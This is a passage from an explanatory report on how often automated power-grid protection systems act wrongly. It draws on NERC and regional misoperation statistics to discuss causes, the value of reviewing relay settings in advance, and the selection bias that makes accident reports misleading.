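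The person also needs to be able to see what the system is doing. In 2024, NERC recorded 27 events in which a grid company completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. One company lost both while replacing a failed satellite clock, because the new time settings were wrong. Such losses are rare. From 2020 to 2024, the computer systems that grid operators rely on were available 99.992% of the time, and an average outage lasted 77 minutes.

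#### Asking before the controller acts

When an automated decision happens too fast for anyone to be consulted, engineers can still consult a person when they write the rule. Suppose a relay will act 10 times in its working life, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time that a decisive fact is missing. A colleague who reviews its settings beforehand would catch half of these problems, each of which would otherwise cost $10 million. The review saves an expected 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 million = $50,000, so it is well worth $2,000 of an engineer's time.

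The reviewer can also look for an action that lowers *L* and so reduces the need to ask, such as opening a dam gate in steps.

### How often protection systems act wrongly

Accidents show how harm happens, but they don't show how often. Power grids have unusually good figures on frequency because companies in North America must report every time a protection system (the relays and related equipment that disconnect faults) acts on the main grid, and whether it acted correctly. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that a misoperation can mean failing to act, acting too late or acting when nothing required it. Its publisher, ReliabilityFirst, is one of six regional bodies that work with NERC.

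The totals for the continent come from NERC, and the last column follows from them.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

Regional figures for 2025 are in the same range. The Midwest Reliability Organization, which covers the central United States and two Canadian provinces, counted 198 misoperations in 3,127 operations (6.3%), according to its assessment in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026). On the western grid, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025*.

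About 1 in 18 sounds high for safety equipment, but the denominator counts only the occasions when a protection system operated. It leaves out all the time when the relays correctly did nothing. North America had about 36,000 high-voltage circuits and transformers in 2024, so there was roughly one misoperation a year for every 33 of them. (This is approximate, because the count also includes misoperations at power stations.)

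A region's misoperation rate can also look worse because total operations fell for a good reason. In the northeast, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and because some equipment failed repeatedly before anyone fixed it. But operations also fell, from 1,752 to 1,559, which NERC thinks probably reflects better weather, tree-trimming and investment. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the rate would have been 10.9%.

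Misoperations also differ in severity. *NERC MISOPS*, a study of NERC's data by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. An unnecessary trip removes one line or transformer, and the rest of the grid can usually carry the power. A relay that fails to trip is more dangerous, because the fault continues until other relays disconnect a larger area.

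#### Causes

NERC attributes 43% of the misoperations in 2024 to human performance. Incorrect settings caused 26% of all misoperations, workers leaving equipment in the wrong state caused 9%, and design errors and logic errors caused 4% each. Relay failures were the other leading cause. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of misoperations in the west to incorrect settings.

Missing context has no category of its own. It would mostly appear under settings, logic and design, rather than under component failures such as broken relays. Settings, logic and design together account for about 370 misoperations, or 1.9% of all operations, but many of those are probably slips such as mistyped numbers.

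The figures exclude other cases. The utility's relays in Virginia worked correctly in 2024, so none of their trips would count as misoperations. Distribution companies and the owners of power lines and power stations must report misoperations, but data centres do not have to, so the count excludes the controls that disconnected the data centres from the grid. The misoperation rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm from missing context, though it shows that protection systems act correctly about 94% of the time.

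Because settings matter so much, there is a good case for reviewing them in advance, and NERC recommends thorough peer review of engineering work. In the southeast, a working group has been comparing how companies prepare their relay settings. Misoperations due to human error there fell by 34% in 2024, although NERC says it is too early to link the two. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of individual misoperations, written for protection engineers, by the end of 2026. The analysis could show how many of the incorrect settings were slips and how many failed to account for a condition on the grid.

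### What accident reports leave out

In 2024, 5.6% of all protection system operations were misoperations. Grid companies reported 60 transmission events that year that were serious enough for NERC to analyse, and 34 of them (57%) involved a misoperation. Someone who read only those reports might therefore overestimate how often protection systems go wrong.

The difference comes from selection bias in how events get into the reports. One of NERC's reporting categories covers unexpected outages, "contrary to design", of three or more pieces of grid equipment. If the relays work and the damage stays small, there is usually nothing to report. Most misoperations don't lead to a reported event either. Even if each of those 34 events had involved three misoperations, they would account for only 102 of the year's 1,085.

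Accident reports also leave out the harm that automation prevents. Suppose a controller acts a million times, preventing harm 5,000 times and causing it 50 times, and investigators write reports on 40 of the harmful cases. Those reports would cover only harmful actions, even though the controller caused harm in one of every 20,000 actions and prevented it 100 times as often.

Prevented harm is hard to count because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. This is fairly easy for a short circuit, which almost always does damage if it continues. The 18,285 correct operations in 2024 therefore prevented a great deal of damage, even if other relays would eventually have cleared many of the faults. Estimating how many collisions an automatic level crossing has prevented is much harder, since nobody knows which drivers would have stopped anyway.

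Some harm caused by controllers also goes unreported. If a pump runs at the wrong pressure for years and the pipes wear out early, there may never be an investigation. Accident reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often controllers help or cause harm, though the error is probably larger for the benefits.

The exposure features have the same weakness, because they come from studying accidents. Suppose 90 out of 100 accidents involved indirect measurement. If 90% of all controllers also rely on it, the feature is unrelated to risk. If only 45% do, those controllers have accidents at 11 times the rate of the others. The features are plausible because it is clear how each one leads to harm, but measuring their effect also requires studying controllers that have had no accidents. For Taum Sauk, that would mean visiting other pumped-storage reservoirs and counting those with loosely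 fixed level sensors that have never overflowed.
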